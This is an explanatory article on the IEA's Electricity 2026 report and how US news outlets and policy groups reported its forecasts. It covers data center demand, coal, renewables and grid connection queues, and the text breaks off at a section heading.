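# How US media and policy groups used the IEA's Electricity 2026 report

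## What does the IEA's Electricity 2026 report say?

*Electricity 2026* forecasts the world's electricity demand, supply and carbon dioxide emissions up to 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, published it on 6 February 2026. Some American news outlets, trade publications and policy groups cited its figures on data centers or solar power. Others cited its warnings about congested grids and high bills, and one Washington group used it in a case against state climate laws.

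The IEA was founded in 1974 to coordinate governments' responses to major oil supply disruptions. It now covers all fuels and technologies, according to its *Mission* page. It has 32 member countries, including the United States, and in February 2026 their ministers invited Colombia to become the 33rd (IEA, 2026). Its annual electricity report reviews recent trends and policies and gives forecasts. The new edition's forecast covers five years, from 2026 to 2030, while the previous edition's covered three, so their cumulative totals are not comparable. According to a notice in *Electricity 2026* (IEA, 2026), the views in the report are those of the agency's own staff, the Secretariat, and not necessarily those of member governments.

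### Energy and capacity

The report measures energy in terawatt-hours (TWh) and capacity in gigawatts (GW). Terawatt-hours measure how much electricity a country uses or generates over a period such as a year. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a 1,000-watt heater uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour. Gigawatts measure how much power a plant can deliver, or a large customer can draw, at a single moment. One gigawatt is a billion watts.

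Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours requires knowing how many hours the equipment runs. A one-gigawatt plant running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 TWh. Hardly any plant runs that much, and a solar farm with the same rating generates far less because it produces nothing at night. The more than 2,500 GW of projects that the IEA counts in the world's connection queues is therefore a measure of capacity, not an amount of electricity.

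### World demand

The IEA expects electricity use to grow by an average of 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030. Its demand chapter, *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, gives totals of 28,200 TWh for 2025 and 33,600 TWh for 2030, which are consistent with that rate. The increase of 5,400 TWh averages about 1,100 TWh a year, compared with 700 TWh a year in the decade to 2025.

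| | Growth in 2025 | Yearly growth, 2026–2030 | Added by 2030 | Share of world increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3% | 3.6% | 5,400 TWh | 100% |
| China | 5.1% | 4.9% | 2,600 TWh | 48% |
| India | 1.4% | 6.4% | 570 TWh | 11% |
| United States | 2.1% | close to 2% | 420 TWh | 8% |
| European Union | 0.9% | 2.3% | 300 TWh | 6% |

Most of the growth happens outside the United States. Emerging economies account for nearly 80% of it, and China alone for close to half. China's increase is about equal to the European Union's total electricity use today. In the IEA's press release, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026), Keisuke Sadamori, the agency's director of energy markets and security, compared the worldwide increase to "adding more than two European Unions."

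The IEA uses "Age of Electricity" to describe a period when electricity use grows much faster than total energy use, at least 2.5 times as fast in this forecast. The phrase slightly overstates the change, because electricity's share of the energy that final users consume rises from 21% in 2025 to 24% in 2030, and other forms of energy still make up about three-quarters.

The report also claims that electricity demand will now grow faster than the world economy, but the evidence for this is thinner. For most of the past three decades, electricity use grew much faster than the economy only around the 2008–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic. 2024 was the first year outside those recessions when it did so, and intense heat waves raised demand that year. In 2025 electricity use grew slightly slower than the economy, which the IEA attributes to the weather. The IEA may well be right about the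 years to 2030, but so far 2024 is the only ordinary year that supports its forecast.

The IEA's recent forecasts also suggest how uncertain the headline figure is. In February 2025 the agency forecast that world electricity demand would grow 4% that year. By the summer it had cut this to 3.3%, partly because the International Monetary Fund had lowered its outlook for the world economy amid uncertainty over tariffs, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025). Demand grew 3%. One percentage point of world demand is about 280 TWh, more than three times the average annual increase the agency expects in US demand.

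### Demand in the United States

American electricity use grew by 2.1% in 2025, after 2.8% in 2024, when a hot summer raised consumption. The IEA forecasts growth of close to 2% a year through 2030, more than twice the average rate of the past decade. That adds more than 420 TWh over five years. Data centers account for about half of the increase, or some 210 TWh a year by 2030. This averages about 24 GW, roughly the output of two dozen large nuclear reactors at full power.

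The IEA describes that share as "around half" in the executive summary (*Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*), "almost half" in the regional chapter's pages on the United States, and "more than half" in the same chapter's overview of the Americas. The differences are small, but a reporter could quote any of the three accurately.

The other half of the growth, which gets less attention, comes from buildings, industry and electric vehicles. Homes and offices will use more electricity for air conditioning and for heat pumps, which heat buildings by moving warmth in from outside. Industry will use more as companies bring production back to the United States and as new semiconductor and battery factories open. The IEA expects consumption per person, counting industry and commerce as well as households, to pass its 2005 peak of 13,700 kilowatt-hours by 2030.

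Some of the 2.1% growth in demand in 2025 came from extra heating during a cold winter, so that part does not indicate a lasting trend. The year had about 10% more heating degree days, which measure how cold it was and for how long, than 2024. The forecast of nearly 2% growth a year relies on data centers and factories, many of which do not yet exist.

### Supply and emissions

Renewables generated almost as much electricity as coal worldwide in 2025, and the IEA said in February that they were overtaking it. In its supply chapter, *Renewables and nuclear keep growing and setting records*, the agency forecasts that renewable output will rise by roughly 1,050 TWh a year, nearly as much as total electricity demand will, with solar panels providing more than 600 TWh of the increase. It expects renewables and nuclear power together to grow from 42% of world generation in 2025 to 50% in 2030.

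Gas-fired generation also grows, by 2.6% a year, compared with about 1.4% over the past five years. The IEA attributes this mainly to rising demand in the United States and a switch from oil to gas in Middle Eastern power plants.

Coal remains the largest single source of electricity in 2030 even though renewables overtake it, because the renewables total combines hydropower, wind, solar, bioenergy and geothermal power. Coal supplies 27% of the world's electricity that year, while solar, by then the largest renewable source, supplies 15%. Gas must also supply less than coal, since renewables, nuclear and coal leave only 23% for gas, oil and everything else.

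The IEA also expects coal's share of generation to fall more steeply than its output. The share drops from 34% in 2025 to 27% in 2030, while coal-fired output shrinks by 0.9% a year, or about 4% over the period. Because total generation is expected to grow by 19%, coal's share would drop below 29% even if coal plants generated as much in 2030 as in 2025.

Power generation emits around 13,900 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than any other energy-related source. The emissions chapter of the IEA's *Electricity 2026* forecasts that global emissions from power generation will stay flat, because the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour will fall by 3.7% a year, from 435 grams to 360, while the number of kilowatt-hours will grow by 3.6% a year. It forecasts that emissions will fall by 11% a year in the European Union and rise by 2.4% a year in India.

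The US outlook relies more heavily on gas. The IEA expects US gas-fired generation to grow by 3% a year and meet the largest part of new demand, with solar second. It expects solar's share of US generation to rise from just over 7% in 2025 to 11% in 2030, while wind stays at around 10%. Solar gains share more slowly in the United States than in the other major economies the IEA compares, partly because of federal policy. The agency expects the country to add almost 250 GW of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2030, a forecast it cut by nearly half after a series of executive orders in 2025 and the passage of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which phases out tax credits. It expects US nuclear output to barely change, even though owners plan to restart two closed reactors, Three Mile Island 1 in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa.

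### Why American coal use rose in 2025

US coal-fired generation rose by 13% in 2025, after falling by almost 3% the year before, while US gas-fired generation fell by 3.6%. Coal generation fell in China and India, and the IEA first estimated that the global total was broadly flat for the year. Later data in the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) showed a decline of around 0.5%, the first since the pandemic year of 2020.

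The agency gives three causes for the American rise: natural gas cost more than in 2024, demand was strong, and coal plants closed more slowly than planned, with support from federal policy. Gas prices matter because grid operators generally run the cheapest available plants first, and coal and gas compete for the same hours in much of the country. When gas becomes more expensive, operators call on coal plants sooner and run them for longer.

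Earlier projections had 15 GW of coal capacity retiring in 2025, but the latest forecast available to the IEA was 6.2 GW, and less than 1 GW had retired by November. The federal government kept some plants open, including J.H. Campbell in Michigan, through emergency orders that last up to 90 days and can be reissued. Operators of three more plants, in Maryland, Wisconsin and Colorado, chose to postpone closures scheduled for 2025. *U.S. Coal-Fired Generating Capacity Retired in 2025 Was the Least* (2026), CleanTechnica's republication of an article by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, gives these details.

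Of the three causes, the price of gas probably mattered most. Keeping coal plants open prevented a fall in coal generation but could not by itself produce a rise, because the plants that stayed open in 2025 had also been open in 2024. Operators had to run them harder. Strong demand gave them a reason to, but demand alone would have raised gas-fired generation too, and gas-fired generation fell. The switch from gas to coal helped raise carbon dioxide emissions from US power plants by 4.3% in 2025, while the world's power emissions stayed level.

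The IEA treats this as temporary. It expects US coal generation to fall by 6.3% a year, leaving it about 28% lower by 2030, and power emissions to fall by 1.4% a year. Plant retirements matter much more over that period than they did in a single year, and the agency warns that it could revise the coal forecast if the federal government keeps delaying them. Tyler Hodge of the EIA wrote that plant owners plan to retire 6.4 GW in 2026, almost 4% of the coal fleet, but that future regulatory decisions could change those plans.

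### The Mid-Year Update

War broke out in the Middle East in late February 2026, about three weeks after the report appeared. It disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas (LNG) through the Strait of Hormuz and temporarily cut the world's LNG supply by nearly 20%. On 23 July, the IEA published its *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026*, with new forecasts for 2026 and 2027. The update doesn't cover later years, so the February figures for 2030 have not been replaced yet.

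The IEA's forecast for world electricity demand has changed little since before the war. The agency now expects demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, reaching 30,700 TWh. The average growth rate it forecast in February would have led to about 30,300 TWh in 2027. Nearly all of the difference comes from better historical data, which raised the IEA's figure for 2025 from 28,200 to 28,600 TWh. Poorer importers of LNG fared worse than the world total suggests, and Pakistan and Bangladesh had to curb their electricity use.

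The war did lead several Asian and European countries to switch from gas to coal for power generation, according to the update's summary, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). The IEA forecasts that gas-fired generation will stay flat in 2026 and recover in 2027, and that power-sector emissions will rise by 1% in 2026 before leveling off. It still expects renewables to overtake coal in 2026, with their share of world generation rising from 33% in 2025 to 37% in 2027.

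Average wholesale prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, while US wholesale prices hardly changed, the IEA reported in its press release, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects US demand to grow by close to 2% in 2026. Egan (2026) gives the exact figure as 1.8% in *IEA: Global Electric Power Demand to Rise in 2026 and 2027*, an article for the trade publisher Industrial Info Resources. Egan also reports an IEA forecast of 3% growth for 2027, which would be faster than in 2024, a hot year, and 1.5 times the average rate the agency forecast in February for the rest of the decade.

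## What did news outlets lead with, and how well did it match the report?

Reporters who covered *Electricity 2026* in February could work from the full report of more than 220 pages, its five-page executive summary, or the press release the IEA issued on the day of publication. Small differences in wording often show which one a reporter used. For example, the press release gives growth in world demand as "more than 3.5%" a year, while the summary gives 3.6%.

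The IEA opened its press release with the growth of electricity demand and the expansion of renewables, gas and nuclear power to meet it. It then turned to congested grids, and ended with household prices and the security of supply. It mentioned data centers twice, both times as one example in a list. It cited the United States as a reason gas-fired generation will grow, and California and Texas as places that have installed many batteries. It didn't mention China, which accounts for close to half of the extra demand, or the rise in American coal use. A reporter looking for American news had to read the executive summary, where the IEA attributes around half of US demand growth to data centers and links the rise in coal use partly to federal policy.

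### Where "Age of Electricity" comes from

The press release's slogan, the "Age of Electricity," was nearly sixteen months old. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, used it in October 2024 to launch that year's *World Energy Outlook*, the agency's long-term study of all fuels. After the Age of Coal and the Age of Oil, he said, "we're now moving at speed into the Age of Electricity." The IEA published his statement in *Geopolitical tensions are laying bare fragilities in the global energy system* (2024), and Axios' *Get ready for the "age of electricity"* reported it to American readers on 16 October.

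Birol also said that this age would be based increasingly on clean sources of electricity. Axios cautioned that carbon dioxide emissions from power generation had risen by 20% between 2010 and 2023 because clean sources had grown more slowly than demand.

The IEA has since been inconsistent about when the age begins. In February 2025 it titled the summary of the previous edition *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*. By November 2025 Birol was saying that the age had "already arrived", according to Argus Media's *Age of electricity has arrived* (2025), and the IEA repeated this in the title of the demand chapter in February 2026. Its July 2026 Mid-Year Update then referred to "the dawn of the Age of Electricity." These statements aren't wrong, because no threshold defines when the age begins, but for the same reason they don't report an event.

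The figure that usually goes with the phrase is the growth rate of electricity use divided by that of total energy use. This ratio was already about two in the decade before Birol's statement. Axios reported a ratio of six for 2023 to 2035, based on the 2024 outlook, while the ratio is at least 2.5 up to 2030 in the February 2026 forecast. In 2025 the ratio was 2.3, with electricity use growing by around 3% and total energy use by 1.3%, according to *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, a chapter of the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*.

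These ratios vary so much partly because the denominator, growth in total energy use, is small. If electricity use grows by 3.6% a year, the ratio is about 2.5 when total energy use grows by 1.4%, and six when it grows by 0.6%. A modest change in the outlook for oil or coal can therefore more than double the ratio even if the outlook for electricity stays the same. The yearly growth rate of electricity use is more useful, and most of the outlets gave it.

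### Five accounts in five days

*Global electricity demand surge forecast by IEA* (Crellin, 2026), published by Reuters on 6 February, summarized the report in five short points. It began with the press release's figure of "more than 3.5%" for demand growth and the forecast that renewables and nuclear power will supply nearly half of the world's electricity, then gave figures on China from the executive summary. It listed data centers among several causes of growth but did not mention their share of growth in the US.

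Axios put that share in its headline the same day. *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* gives it as "50%-ish", a reasonable summary of the IEA's varying wording. The rest of the article is a handful of bullet points on the world outlook. One quotes the IEA as saying that European heavy industry pays more than twice the American level for electricity. That comparison is in neither the press release nor the executive summary, so Axios evidently read further into the report.

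Two trade publications followed on 9 February. PV Tech published *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* (2026) for the solar industry. *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility* (2026) appeared in Nuclear News, the magazine of the American Nuclear Society, a professional association. A day later, the general news site Semafor ran *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026), a three-paragraph item in its energy newsletter.

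| Outlet | Date | Opens with | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crellin, for Reuters | 6 February | World demand growth, and nearly half of supply from renewables and nuclear | Data centers' share of US growth, emissions, prices, connection queues |
| Axios | 6 February | Data centers as about half of US growth | China's share of growth, connection queues, household bills |
| PV Tech | 9 February | Electricity demand growing 2.5 times as fast as energy demand | Coal, power-sector emissions, household bills, the cut in the US renewables forecast |
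| Nuclear News | 9 February | Record nuclear output in 2025 | Coal, power-sector emissions, flat nuclear output in the US |
| Semafor | 10 February | World demand growth, then flat emissions | China's share of growth, household bills |

The specialist titles covered more than their own industries. Nuclear News led with nuclear power but also covered grids, affordability and security of supply, and it was the only one of the five to report that household electricity prices in many countries have risen faster than incomes since 2019. PV Tech led with demand and devoted more space to China, India and Southeast Asia than the general news outlets did. Further down, it gave the expected growth in solar output year by year. It also stated as its own claim that solar is the fastest and cheapest way to add capacity in most of the world, a comparison that the IEA does not make in its executive summary.

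PV Tech's most surprising omission was the IEA's cut to its forecast for new US renewable capacity. The IEA had lowered the forecast by almost half because of changes in federal policy, and solar makes up more than 80% of the capacity it still expects. The cut first appeared several months earlier in the IEA's *Renewables 2025*. PV Tech's regular readers may already have known about it, but readers who came only for the new report would have missed it.

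Only Axios reported that coal will still be the largest single source of electricity in 2030. Crellin and Semafor wrote that renewables were overtaking coal, which is correct, but without the 2030 forecast it gives an impression of coal's decline that the report doesn't support. Electrek, OilPrice and ZeroHedge also covered grid congestion. PV Tech, Nuclear News and Semafor gave it a few sentences, and Axios and Reuters didn't mention it.

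### How much of the growth comes from data centers?

Axios' headline is accurate for the United States. The use it names accounts for half of the 420 TWh that the IEA expects the country to add by 2030, or 210 TWh, so no other use can add more. "Dominate" is a strong word for half, but it is defensible when several other uses share the rest. The headline is about growth, but a hurried reader could think it is about consumption. The extra 210 TWh equals only about 5% of the electricity Americans use now.

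Those 210 TWh are about 4% of the expected global increase of 5,400 TWh. China's increase is twelve times the 210 TWh.

PV Tech wrote that global data center demand would more than double "from 206TWh to over 460TWh" compared with the previous five years. Data centers added 206 TWh of demand between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects them to add a little over 460 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Most readers will probably mistake these increases for total consumption in 2025 and 2030.

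The matching chart in the IEA's full report shows growth over five-year periods but doesn't print the values. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of a study from April 2026, provides stronger evidence. It estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025 and forecasts 950 TWh for 2030. The difference is 465 TWh, which nearly matches PV Tech's 460 TWh if that figure is an increase. If it were the total for 2030, data centers would use less electricity that year than in 2025.

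With 460 TWh as the increase, data centers account for about 8.5% of the growth in world demand.

| | Total growth, 2025–2030 | Growth from data centers | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 420 TWh | 210 TWh | 50% |
| All other countries | 4,980 TWh | 250 TWh | 5% |
| World | 5,400 TWh | 460 TWh | 8.5% |

The row for all other countries, which is the world figure minus the American one, suggests how unusual the United States is. The country accounts for nearly half of the world's growth in data center consumption but 8% of the growth in overall electricity demand. Elsewhere, data centers add much less to demand than air conditioners, factories and cars. India alone will add 570 TWh, more than data centers will add worldwide. Transport will also add more than data centers, mainly because of electric vehicles, and will account for over 10% of world growth according to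 the IEA.

Comparisons between data centers and buildings need more care, because the IEA counts data centers as part of the buildings sector. It expects buildings to contribute 49% of the growth in world electricity demand, or about 2,650 TWh, and attributes almost half of that to air conditioning, data centers and heat pumps combined. Without data centers, air conditioning and heat pumps account for roughly 800 TWh. A news story could correctly say that buildings add more to demand than data centers do, but it would be counting data centers on both sides of the comparison.

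The 8.5% could be too low. Data centers' consumption rose by 17% in 2025, and the IEA's forecast for 2030 implies growth of about 14% a year. If growth continued at 17%, data centers would add about 580 TWh by 2030, still only a little more than a tenth of the total increase. The IEA thinks shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections have made a much faster expansion less likely in the next few years, but it sees more room for a higher figure after 2030.

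Axios had made the same point about proportion in October 2024, when it reported that data centers were a small part of the growth in world demand across the whole range of the IEA's estimates, though they can strain local power markets because so many are close together. In February 2026, Axios put the US figure in its headline, and the only world context it gave was the remark that global growth has "no single reason."

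Nuclear News didn't give the American share, but it made data centers sound more important worldwide than the IEA does. It wrote that artificial intelligence, data centers and other new technologies were driving the growth in consumption, and that the report also cited electric vehicles, air conditioning and industry. That passage draws on the abstract of the full report, where the order is reversed. The IEA first names the electrification of industry, transport and buildings, then adds that growth is "also coming" from artificial intelligence and data centers.

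### The same share in the *Global Energy Review*

In April 2026 the IEA published another report, the *Global Energy Review 2026*, with a very similar statement about American data centers. It looks back at 2025 and covers the whole energy sector, including demand for every fuel, electricity, the spread of new technologies and carbon dioxide emissions, according to the IEA's press release, *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). *Electricity 2026* covers only the power sector, and most of its figures are forecasts.

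The *Review* attributes around half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025 to data centers. *Electricity 2026*, the February report, forecasts that they will contribute around half of the growth from 2026 to 2030. It also lists data centers among the reasons demand grew in 2025, alongside a strong economy and a cold winter, but gives no share for that year. An article that cites *Electricity 2026* for data centers' share of past growth has therefore probably mixed up the two figures.

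Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*, a Bloomberg story about the *Review*, keeps to the past tense and quotes the agency's "around 50%" for the United States. It reports that worldwide electricity use grew by 38% for electric vehicles and 17% for data centers, but that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main causes of growth. Electric vehicles and data centers contributed less because they grew from a small base. Data centers added about 70 TWh of the worldwide increase of around 800 TWh in 2025, or roughly 9%, which is very close to the 8.5% implied by the forecast for 2030.

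The claim about the US share in 2025 deserves more trust than the claim about the years to 2030. The 2025 share is an estimate of something that has already happened, and the IEA's main difficulty is that technology companies disclose little about their electricity use. The agency has asked for more systematic disclosure. The share for the years to 2030 also depends on data centers that companies have announced but may not build.

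Still, the *Review*'s figures make the forecast look less bold than headlines about a "surge" suggest. US demand grew 2% in 2025, or a little over 80 TWh, and data centers accounted for about 40 TWh of that. The forecast of 210 TWh over five years averages 42 TWh a year. Both numbers are rough because the IEA rounds the growth rate and data centers' share of it, but they imply that data centers would meet the forecast by adding about as much demand each year as they did in 2025.

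A smaller discrepancy between the two reports is in how they compare US demand growth with past averages. The *Review* puts growth in 2025 at more than three times the average of the previous decade. In February the IEA described nearly the same rate, close to 2% a year, as more than twice the average of the past decade. The February average covers 2016 to 2025, so it already includes the strong growth of 2025.

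### Half of the world's electricity

All the outlets except Axios reported that renewables and nuclear power will together generate about half of the world's electricity by 2030. PV Tech called this "an 8% increase" on today's share, but a rise from 42% to 50% is eight percentage points, or 19%. Total generation also grows by 19%, so renewables and nuclear will produce about 42% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025, about five times the growth a reader might infer from the 8%.

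Crellin made an error of the same size in a summary for Reuters, writing that generation from renewables would grow by 1,000 TWh "by the end of 2030". The IEA expects that much growth every year, so the increase by 2030 is more than 5,000 TWh. Crellin also reported that China alone would add as much demand as the European Union uses today, about 2,600 TWh. Readers who put the two statements together would conclude that growth in renewables will cover less than half of China's increase, but the IEA forecasts that renewable output will grow almost as much as global demand.

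The sentence on gas has a similar problem. Crellin writes that global gas use will rise "by an average of 2.6% by the end of 2030", but the IEA forecasts growth of 2.6% a year, which adds up to about 14% over five years. The forecast also covers only gas used to generate electricity, not the gas burned in homes and factories.

The IEA's press release grouped renewables with nuclear power, and the outlets did the same, which also obscures what each contributes. The IEA forecasts that nuclear output will grow by 2.8% a year and total electricity demand by 3.6%. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity will therefore shrink slightly, from about 9%, and the group's whole gain of eight percentage points will come from renewables. Nuclear News correctly reported that 2025 was a record year for nuclear power, but nuclear's share fell slightly that year too, because its output rose by 1.2%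 while demand rose by 3%.

Nuclear News quoted the IEA's statement that China will account for around 40% of the world's growth in nuclear generation. It didn't add that US output will grow by only 0.3% a year on average, or that the US share of world nuclear generation will fall from 29% to 25% by 2030, though these figures would also have been relevant for an American magazine. The IEA gives a good deal of space to the small reactors that technology companies are backing, but most of them will start up after the forecast ends.

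Nuclear News also described the renewables in the 50% as "mainly solar." Solar will supply 15% of the world's electricity in 2030, a little more than a third of the renewable total. The description would fit the growth in renewable output, more than half of which comes from solar.

PV Tech also made small mistakes with units and dates. It wrote that solar would add "over 600TWh of new capacity annually" and that China would add capacity equal to the European Union's consumption. Both figures are amounts of electricity, not capacity. A year's growth of 600 TWh corresponds to an average output of about 68 GW, and the solar capacity needed to produce it must be several times larger. Readers in the solar industry, who are used to seeing capacity in gigawatts, would notice the mistake, but others might compare the figure with the capacity of power plants. PV Tech also gave the forecast period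 as four years, apparently counting from 2026 to 2030, while the IEA counts five years of growth from the end of 2025.

None of this affects PV Tech's main message, which was that renewables and nuclear power would satisfy the world's growing demand. That is correct globally, since their combined growth is about equal to the growth in demand, but not in the United States, where the IEA expects gas to meet the largest part of new demand.

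### Coal and the Trump administration

Of the five outlets, only Semafor reported that American coal use had risen. It contrasted the rise with flat global emissions and falling coal use in India and China. It attributed the rise to higher natural gas prices and "the Trump administration's push to delay coal plant ..."

The politics in Semafor's story came from the IEA's full report, and Semafor added only the president's name. In the executive summary the IEA wrote only of "federal policy", but in its chapter on the Americas it warned that it might have to revise its coal forecast because of support for coal by "the current US Administration". It also wrote that the government had taken measures to delay retirements. Axios was vaguer and ended by telling readers to watch how White House policies change the American power mix.

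Semafor simplified the government's motive when it wrote that the administration wanted to keep coal plants open to meet demand from data centers. The IEA attributes the delayed closures to strong growth in electricity demand generally, and only partly to data centers.

Semafor also wrote that coal use "ticked up", which is too mild for a 13% increase in one year. The IEA may be partly to blame, since it gave no number for the American rise in the executive summary and put the 13% in later chapters. Semafor was careful about the outlook, reporting that coal use should decline again if planned closures go ahead, the same condition the IEA attaches to its forecast.

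### An article with last year's forecast

Eleven days after the report was published, EUCI, a company that runs courses and conferences for the power industry, posted a news article about the IEA's outlook. *Global electricity demand set to surge in the next three years* (Jaffe, 2026) quotes Keisuke Sadamori's statements from the press release of 6 February 2026, but the surrounding forecasts come from the previous edition, published a year earlier.

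Jaffe's figures match the IEA's summary of the 2025 edition too closely for coincidence. Jaffe reported growth of 4.3% in 2024, a further 3,500 TWh of demand by 2027, and a 15% share of growth for advanced economies, all of which are in that summary. The summary also contains the shares of electricity in energy use that Jaffe gave for China, the United States and the European Union. Jaffe also quoted the agency's explanation that its US forecast was "an upward revision from our forecast in January 2024." In the new edition, the IEA put growth in 2024 at 4.4%, extended the forecast to 2030 and raised the advanced economies' share to about 20%.

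The "next three years" in Jaffe's headline were thus 2025 to 2027. The first of those years was already over, and its growth had fallen short of the old forecast. Jaffe also wrote that the 3,500 TWh exceeded Japan's yearly electricity consumption. The IEA wrote in its summary that each year's growth would exceed Japan's yearly consumption, so the three-year total is more than three times that amount.

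Some of the old figures do little harm, because both editions forecast US demand growth of 2% a year and named data centers as a major cause. The gas forecast has changed much more, which is a serious gap for a company whose customers include US utilities. In the 2025 edition, the IEA expected gas-fired generation to decline in the Americas and grow by only about 1% a year worldwide. Jaffe accordingly told readers that gas would meet 2% of the world's new demand in 2026. A year later, the agency forecast that US gas-fired generation would grow by 3% a year, and it expected solar to reach a tenth of US electricity in 2028 rather than by 2027.

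## Does the report say the power grid is not ready?

The IEA's *Electricity 2026* calls the lack of grid capacity a "critical bottleneck in many regions" and estimates how many stalled projects could connect before new lines are ready. Its wording is narrower than that of two energy news sites, Electrek and OilPrice, which said in February 2026 that the grid was falling behind demand.

### Where the warnings came from

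Lewis (2026) covered the report for Electrek under the headline *IEA: Electricity demand is rising fast, and grids can't keep up*. The article says that demand is outrunning grid expansion in many regions, which is close to the IEA's view, but it goes further in saying that generation "isn't the main bottleneck anymore." The IEA says that grid investment has lagged far behind investment in generation, but it doesn't rank the two as obstacles. In a closing comment labeled as Electrek's own, Lewis warns of "a hard physical limit." This seems inconsistent with the article's earlier statement that up to 1,600 GW of waiting projects could connect without entirely new lines.

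OilPrice published *Electricity Demand Is Surging—The Grid Isn't Ready* on 10 February, using demand figures from the IEA. The article's summary also warns that grid constraints could cause power shortages and weaken the United States in the global AI race, but those warnings come from the energy research firm BloombergNEF and the bank Goldman Sachs, not the IEA.

Goldman Sachs gave its warning a month before the report came out. On 6 January, Samantha Dart, the bank's co-head of global commodities research, told a conference in Miami that almost all US grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). Grids typically aim for a reserve margin (the gap between peak demand and available generation) of at least 15%, according to a fuller version of the story in Insurance Journal (2026).

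OilPrice's summary treats a shortage of power plants and a shortage of grid connections as one problem. Dart was talking mainly about plants, while the IEA's queue figure is about connections. A region can have enough plants and too few lines, or the reverse. The problems are related, because a plant waiting for a connection adds nothing to the reserve margin, but building a line doesn't solve a shortage of generation.

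The trade site Oil & Gas 360 republished the OilPrice article with credit, so the two are not independent readings of the report. An April post on the financial blog ZeroHedge, *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use In 2025*, summarizes the *Global Energy Review* rather than *Electricity 2026*.

In November 2025, three months before *Electricity 2026* appeared, Fortune ran an Associated Press story by St. John (2025) under a similar headline, *The world isn't ready for the electricity surge that's coming, IEA warns*. The story covered that year's *World Energy Outlook*, and nobody in it says that the world isn't ready. The closest it comes is the IEA's advice to quickly improve grids and storage.

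Writing for the trade site Enlit, Latief (2026) presented the same findings as a call for action, under the calmer headline *IEA urges grid and flexibility plan to meet electricity boom*.

### Why projects wait

The IEA's main explanation is that grids take longer to build than the projects that connect to them. Planning, permitting and completing new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years, compared with 1 to 5 years for a solar or wind project and 1 to 3 for a data center. Debbie Lew gave similar figures in a US National Academies webinar series, saying that a data center takes two to three years and new or upgraded transmission at least seven (Warnick, 2026, *As electricity demand grows and risks increase*).

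Money is the other constraint. The world spends about $400 billion a year on grids, and the IEA says this must rise by about 50% by 2030 to meet the demand it forecasts. PV Tech put the resulting total at about $600 billion a year. Some of the increase will go toward higher prices rather than additional grid, because prices for key components have nearly doubled in five years. The IEA presents the extra spending as a requirement for meeting demand, which it still expects to grow by 3.6% a year. The phrase "can't keep up" instead implies a prediction that the world won't spend enough.

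Before a developer can build a large power plant, the project goes through a connection queue, in which the grid operator studies how the plant would affect the network, decides which lines or transformers need upgrading, and assigns the costs. Berkeley Lab, a US government research center in California, describes this process in *Queued Up* (2025), the standard annual survey of American queues. If the developer accepts the terms, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement. The developer also needs land, permits, equipment, financing and a buyer for the power, and can drop out at any point.

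For years it was cheap to apply to connect to the grid, and developers couldn't know what a connection would cost until the grid operator had studied it. Many therefore applied for more sites than they meant to use and kept the ones with the lowest costs. *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025* (Zhang and Talley, 2026) calls this the "shotgun approach." It inflated the queue totals. It also slowed the studies, because when one project left, the operator often had to recalculate the upgrades for those behind it.

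Most of the capacity in grid connection queues never gets built. Of the US capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Developers withdraw more than 40% of capacity even after signing a connection agreement for it. If 13% of the 2,061 GW of generation and storage in US queues at the end of 2025 were built, that would add about 270 GW. The share could be higher in future because newer rules discourage speculative applications.

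### What the 2,500 GW counts

The IEA's total of more than 2,500 GW covers renewables, storage and large users of electricity such as data centers. Because it includes projects that would consume power as well as projects that would supply it, the total measures pressure on the grid rather than unused generation. Electrek and OilPrice both reported this correctly.

The IEA's total of 2,500 GW can't include every request in the world's queues. The 2,061 GW in the United States is more than four-fifths of it, and that figure excludes requests from large users. Walton (2026) reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that Texas alone had 438 GW of those requests in June 2026. The two American figures add up to 2,499 GW, which would leave almost nothing for China, Europe or India. The IEA's chart of waiting renewables and batteries covers only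 projects at an advanced stage, and the 2,500 GW probably does too. Dividing an American total by the IEA's would therefore give a meaningless share.

The IEA's earlier warnings are also not directly comparable with the 2026 report. In 2023 the agency counted 1,500 GW of renewable projects at an advanced stage, in a press release titled *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link in clean energy transitions*. That figure left out large users and storage, so the backlog has not necessarily grown by 1,000 GW since then.

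Requests from large users may be even less reliable than those from power plants. Data centers make up almost 90% of the Texas queue, or about 390 GW. The IEA expects average demand from all US data centers to grow by about 24 GW by 2030. If that forecast is even close to right, most of the Texas projects can't be built by then, even if data centers run well below the capacity they request.

### How the IEA would connect projects sooner

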